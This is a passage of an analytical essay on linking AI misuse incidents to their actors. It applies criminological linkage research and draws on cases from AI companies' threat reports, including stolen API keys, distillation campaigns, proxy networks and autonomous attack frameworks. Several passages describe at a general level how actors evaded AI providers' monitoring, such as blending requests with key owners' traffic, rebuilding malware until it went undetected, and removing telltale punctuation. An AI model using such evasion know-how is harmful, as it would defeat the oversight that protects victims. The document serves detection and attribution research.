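Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for the registry. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels visible. This check can catch mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues rightly do not present it as independent agreement. They marked the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 records.

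The MIT AI Risk Repository states that the language model used for its tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The project gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether this means a kappa of 0.5 or 0.9, but it says that an article is forthcoming.

Most studies that do report agreement between coders coded other things. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, for example, labelled how organisations responded to incidents. Its two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, and a language model reached 0.84 with one of them and 0.88 with the other.

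For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers identified which work tasks were involved in 100 incidents, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.89. A language model reached 0.76 against their agreed answers, and 0.97 after the researchers refined its instructions. They measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

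Causes are harder to code from the outside. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders twice labelled 150 of the 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement on the type of failure (alpha) fell below 0.80, so the study treats every finding that depends on those labels as provisional.

Engineers working on incidents in a production AI service classified causes more consistently. They sorted 156 failures into four root causes, including infrastructure and model configuration, and a second labelling of 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89 (*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025)). With so few cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. The comparison is loose because the categories differ, but it fits the idea that people agree more about causes when they have technical records and a few well-defined choices.

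Language models do not always label incidents as people do. When three people labelled five security incidents for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), ChatGPT's agreement with them was only about 0.55, though that model is now old and five incidents is a very small sample. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared a model with people on two questions, but it used a single run and had too few raters to show that the model was as good as people.

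Researchers can also have several models code the same text. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on the category of each of 6,639 incidents and flagged those where the models could not agree. This helps find doubtful cases, but it can miss mistakes that the models share. The paper presents its counts for social harms, which rest on 342 incidents written like news stories, as less reliable than its counts for security flaws.

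Using one model with fixed instructions helps linkage because differences between coders no longer make similar incidents look different. But the model may make the same error everywhere. If it records a system as having no safeguards whenever a report doesn't mention any, hundreds of unrelated incidents will appear to share a flaw. None of these studies measured agreement on the details most useful for linking actors, such as how a fraudster approached victims.

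### When a report doesn't mention a feature

A police officer completing a ViCLAS booklet has to consider a long list of questions, but a journalist has no such list and may leave out the model's version or the scammer's wording because readers don't need them. So if a news report doesn't mention a feature, the feature is usually unknown rather than absent. The registry's rules require safeguards to be entered as "unknown" when the source doesn't mention them.

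Researchers often lose the distinction between absent and unknown features when they prepare crime databases for analysis. In the British data that Zhan and colleagues used, a 1 means that someone observed a feature and a 0 means that it was unobserved or unrecorded. About 91% of the values are zeros. Slater and colleagues' data also had a single code for "absent" and "unknown".

Differences in how much detail reports include can distort a similarity score in both directions. Suppose one ring commits two frauds in exactly the same way, with six notable features. The first news report mentions all six and the second mentions only three of them. Jaccard's coefficient, the number of features two cases share divided by the number present in either, is 3/6, or 0.5. Now suppose two unrelated rings each commit a fraud, and both reports are short and mention only a celebrity deepfake and a promise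 of high returns. Their score is 2/2, or 1, which is higher than the score for the linked pair.

Scores that count shared absences as similarities have a different problem, which is that they can be high even when two reports have no features in common. Suppose a form has 20 features and each report mentions two, with no overlap. The other 16 are absent from both, so the score is 16/20, or 0.8.

Jaccard's coefficient avoids that error by ignoring shared zeros. Woodhams and colleagues relied on this when they added 123 Finnish offences to their five-country study. The Finnish records covered only 42 of the 166 features, so the researchers entered 0 for the rest. They compared Finnish crimes only with one another, so the added zeros could not create false differences. But the AUC for Finland was just 0.56, barely better than guessing, against 0.76 to 0.85 in the other countries. The researchers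 suggest that the shortage of behavioural detail may explain the low AUC. That is plausible, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 55 linked pairs.

Recording each feature as "yes", "no" or "unknown" makes it possible to compare two incidents only on features that are known in both. This works only if someone has looked for each feature and recorded "no" when it was absent. News reports mostly describe what happened and seldom list what didn't. If every known value is "yes", any two incidents with at least one known feature in common will match perfectly.

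Leaving gaps where information is missing is honest, but it also leaves little to compare. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether safeguards worked. Only the other 97 can be compared with each other on this feature, and they make up about 4% of all possible pairs. An analyst should therefore report each comparison's score together with the number of features it used.

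Missing details are unlikely to be random. Two articles by the same reporter may cover the same points and make unrelated incidents look alike. If one ring commits fraud in two countries, different reporters will probably cover the cases and may record different details, which would hide the kind of link investigators most want to find.

### Fields that linkage would need

A database for linkage could have far fewer questions than the ViCLAS booklet, provided that coders answered every question and marked what they didn't know. The table lists the fields that seem most useful. Developers and platforms may hold many of the missing details, and reporting laws could lead them to disclose some.

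| Field | Needed to link by | In today's public records? |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place of the event | Both | Partly; dates vary in precision and the Agent Incident Registry has no country field |
| How the actor approached the target, step by step | Actor | Partly; mostly in the text of reports |
| Exact wording, images or files | Actor | Rarely |
| Accounts, addresses and payment details | Actor | Rarely |
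| Product, model and version | Cause | Partly; the version is often unknown |
| What set off the failure | Cause | Partly; the registry has a field, but 113 entries are "other" |
| Tools the system could use | Cause | No; unknown in all 487 registry records |
| Safeguards, and whether they worked | Cause | Rarely; the registry's sources are silent on the outcome in 390 records |
| Technical cause, marked known or potential | Cause | Partly; in the optional GMF taxonomy |
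| Independent proof of the source | Both | Rarely |

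## Behavioural consistency: do actors repeat themselves?

Good records help an analyst link incidents only if the people behind the incidents tend to repeat their behaviour. To measure this consistency, a researcher must already know which acts were committed by the same actor. An analyst comparing two unsolved incidents doesn't know this and can see only how similar the records are.

Similar records don't always come from one consistent actor. In October 2025 OpenAI described a network that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking the president of the Philippines and democracy activists from Hong Kong. The social media accounts that published them somewhat resembled "Spamouflage", a long-running influence operation from China, but OpenAI found no technical links between the two. The resemblance may mean that one actor kept its habits, or that two actors work in much the same way. Uneven records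 can also cause the opposite mistake by making one ring's scams look different from each other.

Researchers avoid part of this problem by measuring consistency within linked pairs from solved crimes, though only in the behaviour that someone recorded.

### Why one person behaves differently from day to day

Early personality psychologists expected each person to behave consistently in almost every situation. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes how Theodore Newcomb tested this in the 1920s by following 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp. Newcomb recorded, for example, how much of the time each boy talked at meals. If some boys were more outgoing in general, those who were unusually outgoing in one situation should have been so in the others too. But the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14, where 0 means no relation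 and 1 a perfect one. Later researchers kept finding similar results.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports of feelings from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Each person's average level was highly consistent, but single responses seldom were. This finding is of little help to an analyst who has only one or two incidents from each actor, and so has almost nothing to average.

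*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) argues that much of the variation has a pattern. A person behaves similarly in situations they experience as similar, so they can be consistent and still do different things in different places. The evidence came from another summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how each child reacted to five kinds of event: teasing or threats from another child, a friendly approach from another child, praise from an adult, a warning from an adult, and exclusion from an activity as a punishment.

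For each kind of event, the researchers measured how far each child was above or below the group norm. They calculated the resulting profile twice for every child, from two separate sets of events. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when other children were friendly. The average correlation between a child's two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. These correlations would have averaged about zero if the profiles reflected only noise.

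Mischel and Shoda call these patterns "if... then" relations. Suppose a fraudster flatters victims who reply eagerly and threatens those who hesitate. An analyst who compares only the flattery and threats that victims report will see two different offenders. If the analyst also knows how each victim first responded, they may recognise the same person in both cases. The record therefore needs to include the situation as well as the behaviour.

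How the actor sees the situation also matters. The camp researchers did not sort events by place, such as the dining hall or the playground, because a child may meet teasing or praise in either. Similarly, a fraudster may see a romance scam and an investment scam as the same kind of job, although a database files them separately. Mischel sees no theoretical reason to expect similar behaviour in different situations "unless they are functionally equivalent in meaning".

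The theory explains why the same person can behave differently in different situations, but it's hard to use on unsolved cases. A correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The children were attending a treatment programme for behaviour problems, and the study lasted one summer. Learning each child's pattern also took many hours of observation, whereas an analyst may have two news articles. An analyst who doesn't predict the differences beforehand could defend almost any link by supposing that mismatches between the incidents came from differences in the situations.

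### Which criminal behaviours recur

The 2014 review by Bennell and colleagues compares the AUCs for different kinds of behaviour. Across the samples of one British burglary study, the distance between crimes gave AUCs from 0.76 to 0.94, while the AUCs for method of entry, choice of target and property stolen ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. Closeness in time also did well in the studies that tested it.

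The usual explanation is that burglars control where they go, but what they can steal depends on what the occupants own. Personality researchers have also found that people are more consistent in what they control than in what depends on their circumstances. But the gap may also arise because locations are recorded more accurately. Bennell and colleagues find both explanations plausible, and the existing studies can't distinguish between them.

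A low AUC can mean that offenders are inconsistent or that many of them share the same habits. In interview studies, burglars often reported taking much the same things, typically cash, jewellery and documents.

Offenders seem to be more consistent in crimes where they deal directly with a victim. When researchers combined all the recorded aspects of an offender's method, British home burglaries averaged 0.65, while sexual assaults ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. The only sample of serial homicides reached 0.96. Bennell and colleagues suggest four explanations, which nobody had tested: police may record violent crimes more carefully, victims can describe what the offender did, burglary leaves less room for individual habits, or violent offenders follow long-held fantasies.

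In a British sample of 160 commercial robberies, how robbers controlled their victims was about as useful for linking crimes as the distance between them (AUCs of 0.90 and 0.89). This is encouraging for anyone who has no location to work with. Online fraudsters also have to manage their victims, often over weeks of messages. If the comparison holds, those messages could be more useful for linking than the topic of the scam, though no one has shown this for fraud.

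### How alike are two crimes by the same person?

Slater and colleagues measured consistency more directly. Their British sample contained 194 sexual offences by 50 serial offenders and 50 offences by people with only one known offence. They compared every offence with every other on 217 yes-or-no behaviours, which produced 365 linked pairs and 29,281 unlinked ones.

The median Jaccard's coefficient was 0.37 for linked pairs and 0.17 for unlinked pairs, and the AUC was 0.86. If each record lists ten behaviours, two crimes with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Under that assumption, two crimes by the same offender typically shared a little over half of their behaviours, while two crimes by different offenders shared about three in ten.

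Scores for linked pairs varied widely around the medians. Some pairs scored 1, but these had six or fewer recorded behaviours to compare, so part of the apparent consistency came from sparse records. Others scored as low as 0.04. At the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, the method found 79% of the linked pairs and missed about 75. In the missed pairs, the offender behaved differently enough on the two occasions that the crimes appeared to be by different people.

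Slater and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Grubin, Kelly and Brunsdon, who sorted the behaviour of serial sexual offenders into four areas: control of the victim, sexual acts, escape, and personal style. They found that 83% of the offenders were consistent in at least one area but only 26% in all four. An analyst who expects consistency in all four areas will therefore miss most series. Expecting it in only one is more realistic, but an analyst who can choose the area after seeing the cases will find chance matches much more easily.

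Another reason for caution about the 0.37 is that the researchers could not learn how police had first connected the offences in each series. Police may have used DNA or confessions, but they may also have noticed that the crimes were alike. If so, the sample would contain too many consistent offenders, and similarity might well be weaker in unsolved series.

### When an offender changes type of crime

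A harder test of consistency is whether crimes can still be linked when the offender commits a different type of crime. In *The feasibility of using crime scene behaviour to detect versatile serial offenders*, Tonkin and Woodhams (2015) used 749 solved burglaries and robberies of business premises in London, committed by 214 serial offenders. They compared 183 pairs of one burglary and one robbery by the same offender with 131,977 such pairs by different offenders. For each pair, they measured the distance between the crimes, the number of days between them, and how closely the offenders' methods matched on 67 behaviours.

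| AUC for pairs of | Distance | Time | Method | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two burglaries | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Two robberies | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| One burglary and one robbery | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The combined score works almost as well when the type of crime changes. Following Mischel and Shoda, Tonkin and Woodhams suggest that burglary and robbery may feel alike to offenders, even though a robber faces a victim and a burglar usually does not, because burglars and robbers often want quick money and talk about the two crimes almost interchangeably.

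However, place and time account for most of this success. Linked crimes of different types were typically 3 kilometres and 40 days apart, compared with 14 kilometres and 206 days for unlinked ones. The methods used in these linked crimes matched poorly, with a median Jaccard's coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.33 for two robberies by the same offender.

For AI incidents, that is the less useful kind of consistency. If a scam ring moves from fake job offers to fake investments and the analyst has no location, the most relevant figure in this study is the 0.63 for method, which is not much better than guessing. Closeness in time may still help, but online scams are so frequent that many unrelated ones will happen in the same week. The London data could also overstate how well linkage works, because they contain only solved crimes by known repeat offenders.

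### What might stay the same when someone misuses AI

The distinction between what an actor controls and what the situation determines also applies to AI misuse. The wording of a request to a chatbot depends partly on the chatbot, since a person whose request fails will try again in other words. An actor who switches to another company's model may get output in a different style and need more or fewer steps. The actor's targets, language and working hours depend less on the model, so they should change less after a switch.

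Several cases in OpenAI's October 2025 report contain clues of this sort. One group of accounts wrote to ChatGPT in Korean, was active at hours that fitted East Asian time zones, and worked on topics that overlapped with an espionage campaign described by the security company Trellix. This was consistent with what researchers know of North Korean operators, but OpenAI said it could not make an independent attribution. Language and working hours are probably among an actor's most stable traits, but they cannot identify an actor on their own because a whole region shares them.

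The order of tasks may be more specific, provided the analyst looks across accounts. Each of the Korean-language accounts mostly kept to one job. One might adapt browser extensions while another set up servers. Compared in pairs, the accounts would look like the work of unrelated people. The pattern appears only when the analyst sees that the jobs fit together, and by then the analyst has already grouped the accounts. A method that scores pairs of accounts for similarity would therefore give low scores to accounts from an organisation that divides its labour.

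Reused text and code look like better evidence, as people tend to keep what works. In another case, a Russian-speaking malware developer used a few accounts and returned to the same code across conversations. Such a match is convincing when the material is private, but anyone can copy material that is public. OpenAI later found an account in a different influence operation, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", posting images that the network attacking the Philippine president had already spread. OpenAI judged the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", though it strengthened the impression of one.

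### "Stop News", an operation that came back

The clearest published example of an AI actor repeating itself is an influence operation from Russia that OpenAI named "Stop News". OpenAI (2024) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write articles and comments in English, French and Russian. The articles appeared on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the United Kingdom. OpenAI began investigating after reading a threat report by Meta. It thought a marketing company was probably running the operation.

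A year later OpenAI reported that the actor had returned with new accounts. Much was familiar:

- The text went to websites that posed as the same African and British outlets.
- French articles praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised France and the United States, while English ones criticised Ukraine and its supporters.
- The same accounts wrote advertisements for what looked like ordinary Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling, which again pointed to a marketing company with several clients.

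The operators' use of AI had changed a good deal. In 2024 they had stood out for the number of images they made, but now they seldom made any and had turned to short videos instead. Typically they pasted in a long Russian text, asked for a video script, had it translated into French, and then asked for a description and hashtags. In the most elaborate cases they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. Some videos appeared on channels that did not carry the Stop News name, and the appearance of the artificial newsreader who presented them changed between January and June 2025.

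An analyst who relied on heavy use of images to identify the operation would have missed its return. OpenAI doesn't explain how its investigators first noticed the new accounts, but the strongest link it describes is that ChatGPT's text appeared on sites belonging to a known operation. That link depends on where the text was published more than on a recognisable style, so someone who saw only the requests to ChatGPT would have had a weaker case.

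The behaviour that persisted was mostly what the business required. A company paid to praise Russia in French has to keep doing so no matter which employees write the posts, and a fake news outlet with a name and some followers takes effort to replace. Stable personal preferences may explain little of this consistency. It could survive changes of staff, but it could also end suddenly if the client changed its aims or hired another firm. A rival firm that took over the contract might produce the same themes for the same audience, and an analyst could mistake it for the old one.

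Like Stop News, an influence operation called STORM-2035 came back, and OpenAI classed it as "recidivist" in June 2025. But such cases can't show how often actors repeat themselves, because an operation that returned with new websites, themes and languages would probably enter the records as a new one. Companies notice the returning actors who stayed recognisable, just as researchers who use solved crimes may study too many offenders who were caught because of their habits.

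### Do people change their habits when they expect to be watched?

Burglars also want to avoid arrest, yet many behave consistently enough for their crimes to be linked. People who misuse AI may be harder to track because the companies that ban them publish descriptions of what they did. After Meta and OpenAI wrote about Stop News, the French government agency VIGINUM observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically". The timing suggests the operators read the reports, although they may just have found that videos drew more viewers.

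In a plainer example of disguise from OpenAI, a scam network that probably operated from Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave long dashes out of its text, after people online had spent months discussing them as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI also finds that scammers often start again after a ban with some of their behaviour changed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose accounts had ChatGPT draft and polish work reports that revealed how the group thought about its own security.

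This is a serious objection to relying on any particular clue, especially one that has been in the news, but it does less damage to the general premise that actors repeat themselves. Removing the dashes hid the scammers' use of AI, not their identity, and so many users share that punctuation mark that it was never much help in telling one ring from another. The change also took very little effort. Switching to a new language, a new set of victims or a new business model would take far more, and Stop News kept its themes and outlets even after two large companies had exposed it.

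Actors may also have commitments that limit how much they can change. When WhatsApp banned investment groups run by another scam centre described in the same report, again probably in Cambodia, the operators wrote messages blaming the bans on a competitor's false complaints. The excuse makes sense only if they wanted to keep the trust of people they had already approached. A scammer can't easily change identity halfway through a fraud, so consistency may be higher within one campaign than between campaigns. If so, incidents a few weeks apart should be easier to link than incidents separated by a ban and a fresh start.

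AI companies could test these guesses by taking accounts they had linked to one actor through something other than behaviour, such as a payment card, and measuring how similar the activity was before and after a ban. This would probably overstate consistency, because people careless enough to reuse a card may also be careless about changing their other habits.

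## Distinctiveness: do actors differ enough from one another?

Investigators can recognise a returning actor by its habits only if other actors have different habits. Without this distinctiveness, linkage fails even if every actor is perfectly consistent.

Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries on file, and one burglar committed ten of them. This burglar always entered by the back door and fed the household's pets in five of the ten. The other burglars also always entered by the back door, but they fed pets in only five of the remaining 990 burglaries. A search for back-door entries returns all 1,000 cases, so it doesn't help the analyst link any of them. A search for fed pets returns ten cases, half of them committed by the same person. It misses that burglar's other five cases, but feeding pets is still far more useful for linkage than back-door entry, even though the burglar does it only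 half the time. For this reason, some linkage methods give rare features more weight.

An actor's distinctiveness depends on what other actors do, so an actor can lose it without changing its own behavior. The first fraud ring to clone the voice of a victim's relative would have been easy to pick out until other rings started doing the same. Distinctiveness also depends on the comparison group. Writing to a chatbot in Korean sets an account apart among users in Brazil but not among users in Seoul.

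### How much unrelated offenders have in common

In Slater and colleagues' study of British sexual offences, two crimes by different offenders typically shared about three in ten behaviours. Some overlap is unavoidable because almost any offence of that type involves certain acts. That much overlap between two records is therefore not unusual.

The study's AUC of 0.86 means that two crimes by different offenders looked more alike than two by the same offender in about one comparison in seven. Including people with only one known offence made the test more realistic, because police databases contain many such cases and any of them may resemble a series by chance.

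The best behaviours for linking are those that one offender repeats and others rarely show. The way a robber controls victims seems to nearly fit this description, whereas burglars' choices of entry, target and property are much less useful for linking. Police officers' disagreements in Snook and colleagues' experiment suggest that distinctive details may also be the hardest to record.

### Do hacking groups share techniques?

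Hackers who want to steal a company's data have to get in, find the data and take it out, so unrelated groups inevitably share many steps. Combinations of techniques may be more distinctive. Mouchoux and Moerman found little overlap between five groups, which is encouraging, but five groups make only ten pairs, and an analyst may have to tell hundreds of groups apart.

Combinations of techniques are distinctive only if groups choose the techniques more or less independently. Suppose half of all groups use each of four techniques. If the choices are independent, only one group in 16 uses all four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the combination narrows the search a good deal. But if the groups that use one technique always use the other three, half of all groups use all four, and the combination is no more informative than any one of the techniques. Ready-made software that carries out all four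 techniques would have this effect.

### AI tools that make attackers alike

In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had found this way of operating in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A hacktivist, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained attacks on many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic points to publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI, which give anyone who downloads them much of the same functionality.

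This is why Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The company chose its most notable cases, so they may not represent misuse in general. Losing this sign makes it harder to tell what kind of actor is responsible. It matters less when comparing two particular incidents, because sophistication was never much help in telling one state group from another, or one amateur from another. The spread of a common way of working is worse for linkage, because unrelated attackers may now follow the same steps in the same order.

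In September, Google also found that AI let attackers work at a scale usually associated with better-resourced groups, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. One criminal group, TeamPCP, had made some of its malware public, and Google expected others to imitate its tactics. If they do, an attack's resemblance to TeamPCP's work will be weaker evidence that TeamPCP carried it out.

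By November Google was finding ready-made attack frameworks in real use. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed and criminal groups were adopting systems in which several AI agents work together. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes three such systems. Attackers used a framework called CAIRN against targets that included the US aerospace sector, and a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia. The third system, exploit_agent, examined new software updates to identify the weaknesses they fixed, then attacked computers that had not installed the updates.

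A system like exploit_agent could also make timing misleading. Closeness in time helped link burglaries in London, but two strangers running the same software would tend to attack the same weakness soon after the same update.

Google also found that autonomous tools often leave recognisable traces. These help a security team notice an attack, but they identify the tool, not the person using it, and many people can use the same tool. Withdrawing a tool doesn't solve this. The security company ThreatBook discontinued its testing tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

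AI can also make attackers more distinctive by making custom software easier to write. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report, a French speaker labelled GTG-50029, used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented weakness and broke into at least four websites with it. Until someone publishes such an attack, finding it on two websites is good evidence of a common actor.

But actors can easily replace software that took little effort to write. A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware whenever the products detected it. Its code might have been distinctive on any given day without staying the same for long.

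### Stolen keys and borrowed identities

Different people behave alike, which is a problem for the frameworks. Stolen access creates another problem, because one person's behaviour appears under someone else's name.

Companies that build on an AI model usually access it with an API key, a code that identifies which customer's account to bill. Thieves find keys that owners have accidentally exposed, or take them when they break into a company's systems. According to Anthropic, thieves can resell a stolen key, use it to get free computing, and conceal their identity, because their activity appears to be the owner's.

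GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that its requests blended in with the legitimate owners'. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters moved their work onto their victims' keys and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An investigator who trusted the name on the account would have blamed those attacks on the key's owner, who was also a victim.

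A thief's use of several keys can also hide links. Suppose a thief steals keys from two companies that use the model in completely different ways. Each company's account shows eight features of its own, and the thief adds the same four to both. Jaccard's coefficient for the two accounts is 4/(8 + 8 + 4), or 0.2, about what Slater and colleagues found for unrelated offenders. If the analyst could compare only the thief's requests, the score would be 1. Comparing sessions or individual tasks is therefore safer than comparing whole accounts, though separating them is difficult when the thief is trying to blend in.

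Internet addresses can mislead in the same way. In one case from Google's September report, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to collect thousands of other people's login credentials. As CyberInsider explains, the traffic came from the organisation's own legitimate addresses.

A large bill sometimes reveals that an AI account has been stolen. According to Matthews, Google found victims facing more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A thief who uses less may go unnoticed for longer. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the average price of stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, so the problem is probably growing.

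### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Some of the largest known misuse of AI accounts has been for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI developers of covertly copying its models on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report covered these three again and added Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

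| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

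The September figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the developers by how intensively they used Claude. Google faces the same practice, and some campaigns against its models have involved more than 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell.

Repeated behaviour helped Anthropic recognise distillation. In one example, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, tens of thousands of times in total. A single copy would have looked harmless, but the volume, the repetition and the focus on skills useful for training set these accounts apart from ordinary customers.

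The same behaviour was much less useful for telling the developers apart. All three campaigns in the February report followed what Anthropic calls "a similar playbook" and targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. By September, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also using the same technique to recover Claude's normally hidden reasoning. An analyst who compared only methods might have attributed all the campaigns to one developer.

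To decide which developer was responsible, Anthropic relied mostly on other evidence. It compared internet addresses, examined technical infrastructure and request metadata, and in some cases heard from other companies that had seen the same actors.

- For DeepSeek, the accounts showed identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Metadata led to particular researchers at the company.
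- For Moonshot, the campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- For MiniMax, metadata and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its published product plans.

Metadata that leads to a named employee is strong evidence if it is genuine, because it would be hard to explain by coincidence. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check the attributions because its announcement does not include the underlying data. Even if they are all correct, the attributions support technical tracing more than linking by behaviour.

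### When strangers share a proxy network

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there use proxy services, which resell access and forward their customers' requests. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

A method that linked accounts by shared addresses and payment details could connect all of them, producing about 200 million linked pairs. Every link would correctly join two accounts controlled by the same reseller. But an analyst who took the links as evidence about the customers would treat thousands of strangers as one group.

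Anthropic met this problem when it investigated Alibaba. Operators affiliated with the company used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic drew the more cautious conclusion that different organisations often use the same proxy networks. The three companies may have been working together, but sharing a reseller is little evidence of that.

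The same doubt applies to some of the February evidence against DeepSeek. A reseller that manages many accounts might pay for them all the same way and spread traffic across them, so the shared payment methods and coordinated timing could come from the reseller. The metadata that led to individual researchers does not have this weakness, and the case depends heavily on it.

Strangers can also end up behind one account without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was using what it believed was Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Someone who correctly attributed the accounts to Moonshot would be wrong to attribute the surveillance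 to it as well.

Fraudulent resellers can cause the opposite confusion. A group labelled GTG-50021 sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model. If one of those customers reported a harmful answer, they would probably name Claude, and an analyst looking for a common fault would start with the wrong model.

The company that benefits from the requests is also not always the one that sent them. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and those people's requests became part of its training data even though they were not involved in its project. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

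### Do wording, targets and goals stay distinctive?

Defenders of linkage can reply that people who use the same tools still choose their own targets and goals and write their own instructions. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic described, AI carried out or coordinated much of the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. If those choices reflect a person's interests or an employer's orders, they could remain distinctive even after methods become similar.

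GTG-20006's targets were probably a more stable guide to the actor than its code. The actor could rebuild its malware automatically, but it kept returning to the Ukrainian government and makers of military drones. Among its more than 20 targets, Anthropic picked out only two exceptions, a government body in Southeast Asia and another in North Africa.

The targets were not unique to the group, however. Any group working for Russian intelligence might have the same interests, so the targets suggest a sponsor more than a particular team. Anthropic also used the targets in its attribution, describing them as consistent with Russian state espionage, so they can't serve as independent proof that targets identify actors.

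Criminals may change targets more freely. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor motivated by money, used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, repeating one successful approach with small changes. An analyst who linked attacks by target industry would not have connected the earlier attacks to the later ones.

Similar targets can also suggest links that may not exist. Google found signs that the operator of exploit_agent was particularly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. GTG-50029 was a French speaker who attacked European political parties, think tanks and media outlets. Both used AI agents and were interested in the media. They may be the same person, but many people could have reasons to attack European media companies, so the overlap alone would not justify a link.

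Goals distinguish actors better when they are specific. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. If two sets of accounts had that goal, an investigator would have good reason to compare them further. Copying Claude's reasoning is much less distinctive, since Anthropic accuses several developers of it. DeepSeek's use of Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that censors would accept them would set it apart from American developers, but perhaps not from other Chinese ones.

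When developers share a common goal, the timing of a campaign can help distinguish one from another if it follows a company's own schedule. The MiniMax campaign fitted the company's product plans, and most of Xiaomi's copying began just as a free trial of one of its models was ending. Few other developers would have had a reason to follow either timetable. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release, but this does little to identify it, because anyone copying Claude would want the latest version.

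The evidence that wording distinguishes actors is mixed. The repeated data-analyst prompt helped connect accounts within a campaign, but it was generic enough that another developer could have written something similar. The messages that victims receive may be even less distinctive. Google found Chinese and Iranian groups using language models to write or translate deceptive messages, according to SecurityWeek, and such text may reflect the model's style as much as the sender's. An attacker's own instructions to the model could preserve more personal habits, but usually only the AI company can see them.

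None of these cases shows how distinctive the actors are. Measuring distinctiveness would require comparing the wording, targets or goals of actors already known to be different, and counting how often these matched. The companies describe the actors they found most notable, so a reader can't tell how many others had the same interests.

Private projects may be a better clue than any of these. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate known as "frkoo" was building an online shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police website, and kept working on it while using stolen keys. The keys pointed to other people, and many criminals sell stolen cards, but hardly anyone else would have been working on that particular site.

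## Measuring similarity and deciding when to link

Few pairs of incidents share anything as unusual as a stolen-card shop disguised as a French police website. More often they have several ordinary features in common and differ in others, so an analyst needs a consistent way to weigh the evidence. Statistical linkage does this in four steps:

1. Code the features of each incident.
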